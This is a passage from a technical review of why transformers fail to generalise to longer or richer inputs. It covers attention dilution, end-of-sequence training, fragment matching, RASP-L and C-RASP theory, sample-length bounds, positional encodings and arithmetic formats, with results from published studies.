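A longer sequence also gives each head more tokens to choose from. Suppose that one of n tokens is relevant, that the others all have the same score s, and that the relevant token's score is higher by d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the relevant token's weight is

$$\frac{e^{s+d}}{e^{s+d} + (n-1)e^{s}} = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}.$$

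For a fixed d, this weight falls towards zero as n grows. To keep it at some value w, the head needs

$$d = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on n, so d has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Each tenfold increase in length requires d to increase by about 2.3.

| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token if d = 5 | d needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
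| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

Training on short sequences puts little pressure on a model to learn a larger d, because with 16 tokens, d = 5 already gives a weight of 0.91. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that once attention is this sharp, the training signal that would push the other scores lower may fade. The paper also reports the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.7, so d = 5 is realistic for a typical head. But the largest difference was 14.8, enough to keep 60% of the weight on one token among a million if all the others had the lowest score.

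Veličković and colleagues prove that in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, ordinary softmax attention must eventually spread thinly across the input as it gets longer, because the attention scores cannot exceed some limit. How soon this happens depends on the limit. In their main experiment, they trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Untrained positions can't explain the drop, since the items in a set have no order.

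Thinning, too, is probably only part of the explanation. When more items come from the same range of values, the largest tends to be closer to the second-largest, so the task itself becomes harder. Veličković and colleagues tried sharpening the attention at test time, but this raised accuracy with 1,024 items to only 57.7%. They note that the wrong item sometimes had the highest score, and sharpening cannot fix that.

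Singh and colleagues' rotary network is a clearer example because it kept attending most strongly to the right token. They derive the same formula as a lower limit on that token's attention weight, with d as the smallest gap between its score and any other token's. As sequences grew, the weight fell roughly as the formula predicts, and accuracy declined gradually. With absolute positions, accuracy dropped to near chance as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

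### Learning when to stop

A model that generates text also needs a way to stop. Researchers usually add an end-of-sequence token to every training example, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the model can learn that outputs end by then, even though the task has no such limit.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training some networks with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and others without it. They first trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets and tested them on strings about ten times as long. The score measured how reliably a network chose the right type of closing bracket, so it didn't depend on stopping at the right place. Across three nesting limits, networks trained with the token scored 60% to 68%, and those trained without it scored 86% to 98%.

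Training with the end-of-sequence token therefore affected more than the decision to stop. The networks' internal states shifted steadily with position, presumably because a network has to track length to predict the end. On longer strings, the states moved outside the range they had occupied in training, and the networks began to lose track of the open brackets.

Newman and colleagues then tested networks on SCAN, the dataset of commands and actions. Its standard length split leaves an important combination of words out of training, so they also used higher length limits for training that included it. The table gives the share of longer outputs that were entirely correct. For the last two columns, they made each network keep generating until its output reached the correct length.

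| Network and training limit | Trained with the token, free to stop | Trained with the token, made to continue | Trained without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| LSTM, 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| Transformer, 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| LSTM, 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer, 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

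The transformer trained on up to 40 actions got almost all the longer sequences right when it was made to continue, but none when it was free to stop. For transformers, most of the loss in accuracy came from the decision to stop. Removing the end-of-sequence token from training added only 3 to 6 percentage points at the training limits in the table, but it helped more at some others, adding 28 points when the limit was 28 actions. Making the LSTM continue hardly helped when it was trained on up to 22 actions, because past that limit it tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones.

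The results for German–English translation were less clear. Newman and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. On sentences longer than those in training, networks trained without the end-of-sequence token scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than networks trained with it and prevented from stopping. Newman and colleagues suspect that removing the token changes less here because real sentences contain other clues to length. Stopping too early still lowered scores. When they prevented a transformer trained on sentences of up to 15 tokens from stopping, its score rose from 5.2 to 10.4, although part of the gain came from choosing the length that gave the best score.

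Training on long outputs can cause the opposite error. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained on long image captions kept writing after they had covered everything relevant.

### Shortcuts that fit the short examples

A model may also fail because it never learned a method that works for longer problems. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues that transformers often solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of calculations from their training data. The paper represents each calculation as a graph of its intermediate results, and a fragment is a part of that graph. For instance, to work out 7 × 49, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which gives 343. A model that has often seen these steps inside other problems can reuse the result without knowing how to multiply in general.

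To test the idea, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on new questions of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't solve the problem, and neither did training for much longer after accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off. They found the same pattern on logic-grid puzzles and on a task of choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest total.

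Two further findings support the matching explanation. In multiplication and the number-choosing task, the calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong ones. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so it can't have reached those answers by carrying out the written steps correctly.

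This evidence is only correlational, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't look inside the model. People who know how to multiply are also more reliable on calculations they have practised. GPT-3 uses learned absolute positions, and longer multiplications put digits at new positions. Sinha and colleagues found that, after further training, models with such positions did worse when test sentences started at a different position number from the training sentences. Part of the failure on larger multiplications may therefore come from the new positions rather than from a missing method.

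*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of fragment matching. In its simplest task, one table combines two tokens into a hidden intermediate result, and a second table combines this result with a third token to give the answer. Suppose the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) have led to the same answer whenever they appeared with the same third token. A learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable. If it has seen A, B, E but never C, D, E, it can give the same answer to both. Chang and colleagues call an input covered if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example.

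In experiments with transformers about the size of GPT-2, trained from scratch, accuracy on covered inputs depended on the amount of evidence. If two pairs had shared only a few third tokens in training, the models took much longer to learn that the pairs were interchangeable. This confirms that seeing every necessary fragment once is not enough. Outside the covered inputs, accuracy stayed at chance however long training lasted. But the tables were random, so no learner could have worked out the missing entries. Multiplication, by contrast, has a rule that determines every answer, so a model that finds the rule doesn't need to have seen the fragments.

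Other experiments show that models can learn to do without shortcuts. The transformer that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained on small programs used a shortcut early in training but later stopped using it. Sun and colleagues' model solved most logic-grid puzzles one size larger than those in its extra training, whereas Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 failed on larger puzzles. These last two studies used different models and kinds of training, so it isn't clear why their results differed, but training a transformer on small problems does not seem to lead inevitably to fragment matching.

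### Which causes need extra length?

A model encounters untrained positions only when a sequence is longer than those it was trained on. A logic puzzle with more interacting clues but the same number of tokens contains no new positions or distances. The stopping problem depends on the length of the output, so a richer question with a one-word answer doesn't trigger it. It can still occur if the model writes out its reasoning, since richer problems often need more steps.

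Attention can thin out without any extra length, because what matters is how strongly the other tokens compete. Take the head that gives a weight of 0.60 to one relevant token among 100, with d = 5. Now replace ten of the irrelevant tokens with similar-looking ones whose scores are only 1 below that of the relevant token. Its weight becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10e^{-1} + 89e^{-5}} \approx 0.19.$$

Reducing the weight as much would take more than 500 extra tokens of the original filler. Karypis and colleagues found that their largest models could almost always find a single fact in filler text within the training length. To tell the models apart, the researchers had to add up to 31 distractors of the same form as the fact.

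Conversely, extra filler may do no harm even if it takes most of the attention weight. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a task in which a model has to remember the last bit it was told to write and skip instructions to ignore a bit. If the attention head's values cancel out everything from the "ignore" instructions, the head's output depends only on the "write" instructions, and a later step can restore the output's size. More "write" instructions in a sequence of the same length would still dilute the weight on the last one.

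Shortcuts can fail at any length. Within each of Chang and colleagues' tasks, all inputs had the same length, but accuracy still depended heavily on the task's structure. When one token could affect the answer by more than one route, the models did not form a single internal representation of the intermediate result and were less accurate. Writing out the intermediate step reduced the training data the models needed, but it did not fully solve the problem unless they had seen nearly all possible combinations. A better positional encoding would not have helped, because none of the positions were new.

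## Which tasks can a transformer learn from short examples and extend to any length?

Transformers can extend some tasks to longer sequences but not others, even with the same kind of network and training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to count from one number to another, writing out every number in between. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a transformer wrote sequences of 100 almost perfectly. But transformers trained on addition did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than their training examples. The same happened with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

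Zhou and colleagues proposed that the difference depends on how simple a program a transformer would need for each task. Untrained positions can't explain it, because they packed several examples into each training sequence and shifted them at random, so the networks trained on all the position numbers they would meet in the test.

### Short programs for a transformer

RASP, a programming language from 2021, has only operations that a transformer can carry out. A program can apply a function to each token separately. Each position can also select earlier positions by a yes-or-no comparison and average their values, much as an attention head does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each line of code needs at most one layer.

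Zhou and colleagues restricted RASP to a smaller language called RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Its numbers are small integers. A program can check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't halve a position number or add two together. A network could learn position vectors that support such arithmetic up to length 20, but there is no obvious reason that they would still work at length 50.

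Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training examples is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if three conditions hold. One transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must be able to do the same, and the training examples must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. Counting can meet all three. To write the next number, the program looks back for the start marker, reads the two endpoints, and compares the latest number with the final endpoint. It stops if they match and adds one if they don't. Networks trained on counting sequences of a single length, which lack the required variety, didn't generalise at all.

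| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Trained to 50, almost perfect at 100 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained to 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copying a string without repeats | Yes | Trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | None found | Failed |
| Addition | None found | Chance level at 5 extra tokens |
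| Parity | None found | Chance level at 5 extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ in whether symbols repeat, and this small difference changes what the network has to do. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the one after it. In a string of only *a*'s and *b*'s, that symbol occurs in many places, so the network has to keep track of its exact position in the original, which needs position arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow.

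Another experiment tested whether transformers tend to learn programs that are short in this sense. The network had to say whether 20 bits were all ones. In training, the only zeros were among the first 15 bits, so a rule that ignored the last five would have fitted the examples. Yet the trained network was right every time when the zero was among the last five. Looking for a zero anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, while ignoring part of the input would take more.

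Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is not fully formal. They can't say how far a network will extend a task, and finding the shortest program for a training set is probably infeasible. Failing to write a short program also doesn't prove that there isn't one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that training may not easily find a short program even if one exists, because a large transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically.

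### Counting earlier positions

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, restated the conjecture in a form they could prove. They used an extended version of C-RASP, a programming language whose main operation counts the positions up to the current one where some condition holds. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the resulting true-or-false values with "and" and "not". It accepts a string if its last line is true at the string's last position.

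The following program decides whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, a task called majority:

```
A(i) := #[j ≤ i] a(j)
B(i) := #[j ≤ i] b(j)
M(i) := B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)
```

A(i) is the number of *a*'s up to position i, B(i) is the number of *b*'s, and M(i) is true if the *a*'s are ahead by at least one. On the string "abbaa", the program gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
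| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |

M is true at the end, so the program accepts the string. A transformer can do the same with a head that attends equally to all positions so far, because the head's average is then the fraction of *a*'s. This task needs attention to be spread thinly, although that makes it hard to pick out one token in other tasks.

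C-RASP can't compute parity because it has no operation that tells odd counts from even ones, and its other operations can't replace one. In a string that contains only *a*'s, the number of *a*'s up to position i is i, so comparing two sums of counts means comparing two straight lines. Two lines cross at most once, and after that the comparison always has the same result. If a later instruction in the program counts the positions where the result was true, that count eventually either stops growing or grows by one at every position. It is then a straight line too, so the same argument applies to the next comparison. Since the program has a fixed number of instructions, it must give the same answer for all strings of *a*'s beyond some length, but parity changes with every extra *a*.

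A program that can also check whether a position number is even can compute parity when the string contains only *a*'s. If the string also contains *b*'s, the position no longer determines how many *a*'s there have been, and Huang and colleagues prove that such a program cannot compute parity in general.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each context length n, the learner considers transformers that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one that is as simple as possible, or nearly so. Simplicity here means few layers and heads, low numerical precision, small weights, and little attention between distant positions based on position alone. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to n tokens. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many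 algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so the learner eventually rules them all out.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. Suppose one person has the first half of the input and another has the second half, each of length N. For any task that the framework covers, the first person can send a message of a fixed multiple of log N bits, and the second can then work out everything the transformer computes in the second half. Copying a random 1,000-bit string would take a 1,000-bit message, while log₂ 1,000 is only about 10, and the gap grows with length. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, find a similar limit for a single head that attends only by relative position, because the distance to the symbol it must copy grows with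 the string.

Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers handled the longer inputs for the 13 languages with programs but failed on the other four. One of those four looks very easy, since the network only had to tell whether the last symbol other than *e* was a *b*, much like remembering the last "write" instruction in the flip-flop task.

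The agreement is impressive, but the researchers chose the training settings based on performance on lengths up to 100. The results therefore show that suitable settings exist for the 13 languages, not that a typical training run would succeed. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors know of.

### Tasks in which few tokens matter

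The majority task depends on every token in the input. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, where each prediction depends on only a small, fixed number k of earlier tokens. In the paper's model, the other tokens are random background, and the learner is an idealised attention head that scores groups of k tokens instead of single tokens.

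They prove that such a learner can go from training length L to a longer length M under several conditions. The relevant tokens must lie within a fixed distance of each other, the head may use only relative positions, and the relevant group must have a reasonable chance of appearing anywhere in the sequence. Some rule available to the learner must also have an error of at most δ at every length. The error at length M is then at most

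$$\eta_L\,\eta_M\,L\,M^2\,\delta,$$

where the two η terms measure how much the placement of the relevant tokens varies with position and length. If δ is zero, the learner makes no errors at the longer length. Otherwise the bound is very weak. With randomly placed groups, η can equal the length, so going from 50 to 500 tokens multiplies δ by about 3 × 10¹¹. Since the error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is informative only if δ is below about 3 × 10⁻¹². Golowich and colleagues made no attempt to tighten it.

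Their experiments are better evidence that sparsity matters in practice. The researchers marked a few bits in a longer sequence and trained transformers to compute the parity of only those bits. The training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens, and the training method also exposed the transformers to larger position numbers. The test sequences had up to 500 tokens. The transformers generalised better to longer sequences when fewer bits were marked. In ordinary parity, every bit matters, so the number of relevant tokens grows with the input.

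Sparsity can't be a requirement, because transformers also generalise to longer inputs on tasks like finding the most frequent symbol, where the answer depends on the whole input. The theorem holds only while k stays the same. Adding filler doesn't change k, but adding entities that affect the answer increases it, so a guarantee for longer inputs may not carry over to richer ones.

### How long must the training examples be?

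Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training examples are long enough, but gives no way to calculate the required length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general way exists. Suppose a learner is given an upper limit on the size of a C-RASP program that solves its task, along with the correct answer for every string up to length N. No algorithm can calculate, from the size limit alone, an N that is always large enough to identify the task. This is true even for programs of depth two, which can count the positions where a condition on earlier counts holds.

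The proof turns equations into C-RASP programs. For example, the program for x × y = z accepts only strings in which the numbers of *x*'s, *y*'s and *z*'s satisfy the equation. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string starts with two *x*'s, followed by three blocks, each containing two *z*'s and one *y*, along with some marker symbols. The program uses its counts to check that every block has as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s. Yang and colleagues can join such pieces to build a program for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution.

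If anyone could calculate N, they could run this program and one that rejects everything on all strings up to that length. Any difference between the two would have to show up there, so they would learn whether the equation has a solution. But Yuri Matiyasevich answered Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so nobody can calculate N.

The result rules out a general formula for calculating when training examples are long enough. It concerns the worst case, so a particular task such as majority may not need extremely long examples. Earlier researchers had found modest bounds for programs of depth one.

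Transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention, have a computable bound on the length of examples needed. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and Yang and colleagues prove that it can't be improved much in the worst case. For example, a small transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ *a*'s. With p = 20, that is more than a million *a*'s, and on any shorter string the transformer behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings by their compressed length, which is very small for a million *a*'s.

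Fixed precision makes the bounds computable, but it prevents a transformer from computing majority at unlimited lengths. In a long enough string, rounding hides the difference that a single extra *a* makes to the average.

### A few long examples or many short ones

These bounds assume that the learner is trained on every string up to some length. In practice it is trained on only a sample, so a developer must choose both the number and the length of the training examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies both choices together. Its transformers have fixed precision and no positional encoding, and the target must be a function that a transformer no larger than the learner can compute exactly. The training strings are random. The learner may be any network that fits them all perfectly, or one found by drawing weights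 at random until they fit, which favours functions that many weight settings produce.

Suppose there are s letters in the alphabet and N training strings of length up to K. With high probability, the error on strings of any length from K upwards is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K)=\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\bigr).$$

Here B depends on the sizes of the transformers, their precision and the required confidence. The threshold C is an upper limit on the number of stages a string may need to pass through before it shows any difference between the learned function and the target. In the worst case, each letter moves the string to the next stage with probability 1/s, so the factor a_C(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries.

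Take a two-letter alphabet and C = 10. With K = 10, a string is sure to be informative only if all ten letters happen to be the right ones, which has a probability of 1/1,024. With K = 20, at least ten of the twenty letters must succeed, and the probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\binom{20}{10}}{2^{20}}\approx 0.588.$$

Raising the training length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 602. The table shows other lengths, for a case where the bound would require 1,000 strings if every string were informative.

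| Maximum training length K | Chance a_C(K) | Strings required | Total letters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6,628 | 99,400 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1,130 | 28,200 |
| 30 | 0.979 | 1,022 | 30,700 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Below K = 10, the bound guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Above about 25, extra length costs more letters than it saves.

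The value C = 10 is only an illustration. For a real network, C depends on how many different values the network's arithmetic can represent, so it is enormous at ordinary precision. Henry and colleagues therefore use the theory to predict the shape of the trade-off, not how many examples are needed. In their experiments with ordinary training, they kept only networks that fitted every training example and tested them on strings five times as long. On tasks such as checking whether all the letters of an alphabet had appeared, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed. More complex targets needed longer strings and more of them, as predicted. Network size made little difference in training, although it appears in the bound.

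### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) derives the predictions of seven of them for 19 tasks and compares these predictions with three sets of experiments.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples of a fixed size, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new examples of the same size. In the second set, they tested length generalisation by training networks on sizes from 8 to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256. They tried all 27 combinations of three network sizes and nine positional encodings, with five random starts for each. In the third set, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, at sizes from 8 to 128, with three solved examples in the prompt and reasoning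 switched off.

For most tasks, a pass required a score of 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing is right half the time, this means answering 95% of questions correctly. A task passed the length test if at least one of the 135 trained networks reached the threshold at every size up to 256.

The table shows how often each theory's prediction of "easy" or "hard" matched the results. For comparison, the last row shows how often a rule that labels every task "hard" would have matched them.

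| Theory | What it takes to be easy | Same size | Length test | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Checking the order of symbols, without periodic counting | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Problems for shallow circuits of simple logic gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that can also compare sums | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
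| C-RASP | Counting earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Problems that many machines can solve in a few rounds of messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Problems where little information must pass from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Answers that few single-bit changes can alter | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | Nothing | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

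None of the theories fits all the results. Among those that cover the whole set of tasks, C-RASP did best, and it was the only one of them to beat the baseline of labelling every task hard on the length test. The sensitivity theory also did well on length, but it applies only to tasks on bit strings and made six predictions.

The theories predicted difficulty more reliably than ease. Across the seven theories, "hard" predictions matched the length test in 27 of 34 cases, while "easy" predictions matched in only 33 of 68. Altabaa and colleagues explain that an "easy" prediction often rests on weights that someone could set by hand, but that training may never find. In other theories, "easy" only means that nothing rules the task out. For example, every theory that covers nested brackets with limited depth predicts that they are easy. The networks did learn them at a fixed size, but no network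 passed the length test.

C-RASP correctly rates parity as hard, but possibly for the wrong reason. The rating is based on the fact that no C-RASP program computes parity at every length, yet the transformers failed on strings of only eight bits, even with 65,536 training examples. Their accuracy on those training examples was between 50% and 59%, although there are only 256 different eight-bit strings, few enough to memorise. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory is closest to the real cause. Changing any single bit changes the parity, and according to that theory, the weights that compute such a function are isolated points that training is unlikely to reach.

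C-RASP's predictions were wrong for three tasks on the length test: the two bracket tasks and one-hop induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and giving the symbol that followed it. C-RASP predicts that one-hop induction is hard because its counts treat all earlier positions alike and can't single out those that match the current symbol, but the transformers passed in 5 of the 27 combinations. As C-RASP predicts, no network passed with two or three hops, where each answer becomes the starting point for another search. The success on "k-hop" induction described in the paper's abstract is therefore limited to one hop.

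This one success is debatable evidence against the framework. Huang and colleagues had already shown that C-RASP programs can perform versions of induction if they can also refer to neighbouring positions. Altabaa and colleagues tested C-RASP without this addition. The failure may therefore come from leaving out position information, provided the extended language can also handle the exact version of the task they used.

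### Pretrained models and written reasoning

The theories' predictions were least accurate for pretrained language models. The five models passed at the largest size on only two of the 17 tasks, which were checking for a symbol in a list and checking whether a graph contains a given connection. Small transformers had failed the graph task, but they had learned and extended majority, which the pretrained models failed. Six of the seven theories describe only what the architecture can compute. They don't cover how a model splits text into tokens, what text it was trained on, or how learning thousands of tasks at once affects each task.

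They also cover only the computation that produces a single token. With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were binary addition, brackets and one of the harder retrieval tasks. The unusual answer format probably caused the bracket failures.

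The RASP-L conjecture can still help here when applied to each written step. Zhou and colleagues labelled every bit in a parity problem with a letter and trained transformers to go through the 1s in order, writing a plus or minus sign after each to show whether the count so far was even or odd. A short program can then carry out each step by finding the next 1 and switching the sign. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on strings of 50. But networks did worse at naming the most frequent symbol when they had to write intermediate steps first, because the steps needed a more complicated program than the answer did.

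The labels create a new problem because longer strings need more of them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a related language, C\*-RASP. Researchers have proved guarantees for this language with idealised learners, whose training can include growing vocabularies as well as growing lengths.

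## Which changes to training or design help models go further?

Researchers have tried to help transformers generalise further by changing their positional encodings, the format of their training examples, the mix of tasks they learn and the network design. Many of these changes help with longer problems, but few experiments have checked whether they also help with problems that have richer content.

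### Positional encodings

Untrained positions were an obvious cause of failure on long sequences, so much of the early work looked for encodings that would avoid them. ALiBi, which dates from 2021, gives the model no position numbers. It lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j - r\,(i-j),$$

where qᵢ is the query of the current token, kⱼ is the key of an earlier one, and r is a constant that differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With r = 0.1, a token 100 places back loses 10 points, which makes its weight about 22,000 times smaller relative to the current token's. A longer distance only means a larger penalty, so the model never meets a completely unfamiliar position. The drawback is that distant tokens have little influence. In 2023 Ta-Chung Chi and colleagues reproduced ALiBi's performance on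 long text by hiding every token outside a fixed window, which suggests that it did well partly by ignoring most of the text.

Google's T5 encodes position by adding a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens. Longer distances share numbers, and all distances past a limit have the same one, so a distance that didn't appear in training still gets a number that training has adjusted.

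A model can also use no position encoding at all. In a GPT-style transformer, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which is enough for the model to infer the token's position. If a head attends equally to all t tokens so far, the marker at the start of the sequence gets a weight of 1/t, and later layers can work out t from that.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* compared these three options with rotary encoding and fixed absolute position vectors. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and SCAN. For most tasks, they trained on problems of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Transformers without any encoding ranked best on average, with T5's encoding close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.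 All five did almost perfectly at the training lengths on most tasks, so testing only at those lengths would not have shown which to choose.

The ranking matters less for a model that has already trained on long text. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with about a billion parameters on computer code, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. On longer sequences, the rotary model's perplexity rose sharply, while the models with ALiBi and with no position encoding could handle almost twice the training length. But in a preliminary test, all three performed identically after further training on the paper's tasks, whose problems were much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

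Model developers mostly kept rotary encoding and rescaled it. Chen and colleagues divided the position numbers, which prevented most of LLaMA's collapse at 8,192 tokens, and the method became more useful with further training. They extended models from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768 with at most 1,000 extra training steps. Those steps used long sequences, so the final models no longer had to generalise to an unseen length. Rescaling 32,768 positions to fit a range of 2,048 also leaves adjacent tokens only a sixteenth of a step apart, so the model has to learn to make finer distinctions.

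Another approach randomises position numbers during training. The simplest version, from 2021, shifts every number in a sequence by the same random amount, which Zhao and colleagues consider a minor fix with limited benefits. Another version picks increasing numbers from a much wider range, so that five tokens might have positions 3, 17, 40, 41 and 96. This keeps the tokens in order and trains the model on numbers that would otherwise appear only in long sequences. Golowich and colleagues also used larger position numbers in training when they tested parity on a few marked bits. However, the range is still finite, and the model can no longer rely on exact distances between tokens.

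There is little reason to expect any of these encodings to help with a richer problem of familiar length, because training already covered every position in it. The comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues doesn't test this. Some of its tasks add variables as they get longer, but none adds variables while keeping the length fixed.

### Changing the format of sums

The format of an arithmetic problem can matter a great deal. The sum 55555 + 44445 is 100000, but 55555 + 44444 is 99999, so a model that writes the answer from left to right may need the last column to get the first digit right. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain that writing both numbers and the answer in reverse, units first, removes this difficulty. Each step then needs only a fixed amount of information. The model doesn't have to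 write down the carry, because a column produces one exactly when its two digits add up to more than the answer digit just written.

Even with the digits reversed, the model still has to match digits from the same column, and these move further apart as the numbers grow. Giving matching digits a shared position label can help. In 653 + 049 = 702, the digits 3, 9 and 2 would all have the label for units. In 2024, Hanseul Cho and colleagues used such labels to train a small transformer on sums of at most 30 digits and extend it to sums of 200. Sean McLeish and colleagues also tied position information to each digit's place that year, and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on numbers of up to 20 digits.

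These results were impressive, but the labels work because the designer already knows which digits belong in the same column. Ordinary text has no such columns, and Lee and colleagues doubt that changes tailored to one task will carry over to general-purpose models. Success could also depend on chance. In several papers, including *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some training runs generalised to much longer problems than others. None of this work shows an improvement on richer problems, because the extra columns in a longer sum all follow the same rule.

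### Scale and written steps

Without special formats, larger models did little better than smaller ones on longer problems in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, they trained the models on 10 to 21 bits and tested them on up to 40. For short programs that set variables to true or false, they trained the models on 3 to 8 lines and tested them on up to 19. Every model was perfect or nearly so at the training lengths but did much worse on longer problems. LaMDA already used T5's position biases, so a relatively good position encoding didn't prevent the failure.

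Another version of the parity test kept the input at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the models were perfect within that range but no better than chance outside it. Their accuracy swung between almost 0% and almost 100% as the number of ones changed, because they tended to give the same answer whenever a string had far more of one symbol than the other. New positions can't explain this failure. Anil and colleagues suspect that the models counted the ones all at once and had learned the right answer only for familiar counts, instead of updating the parity one bit at a time.

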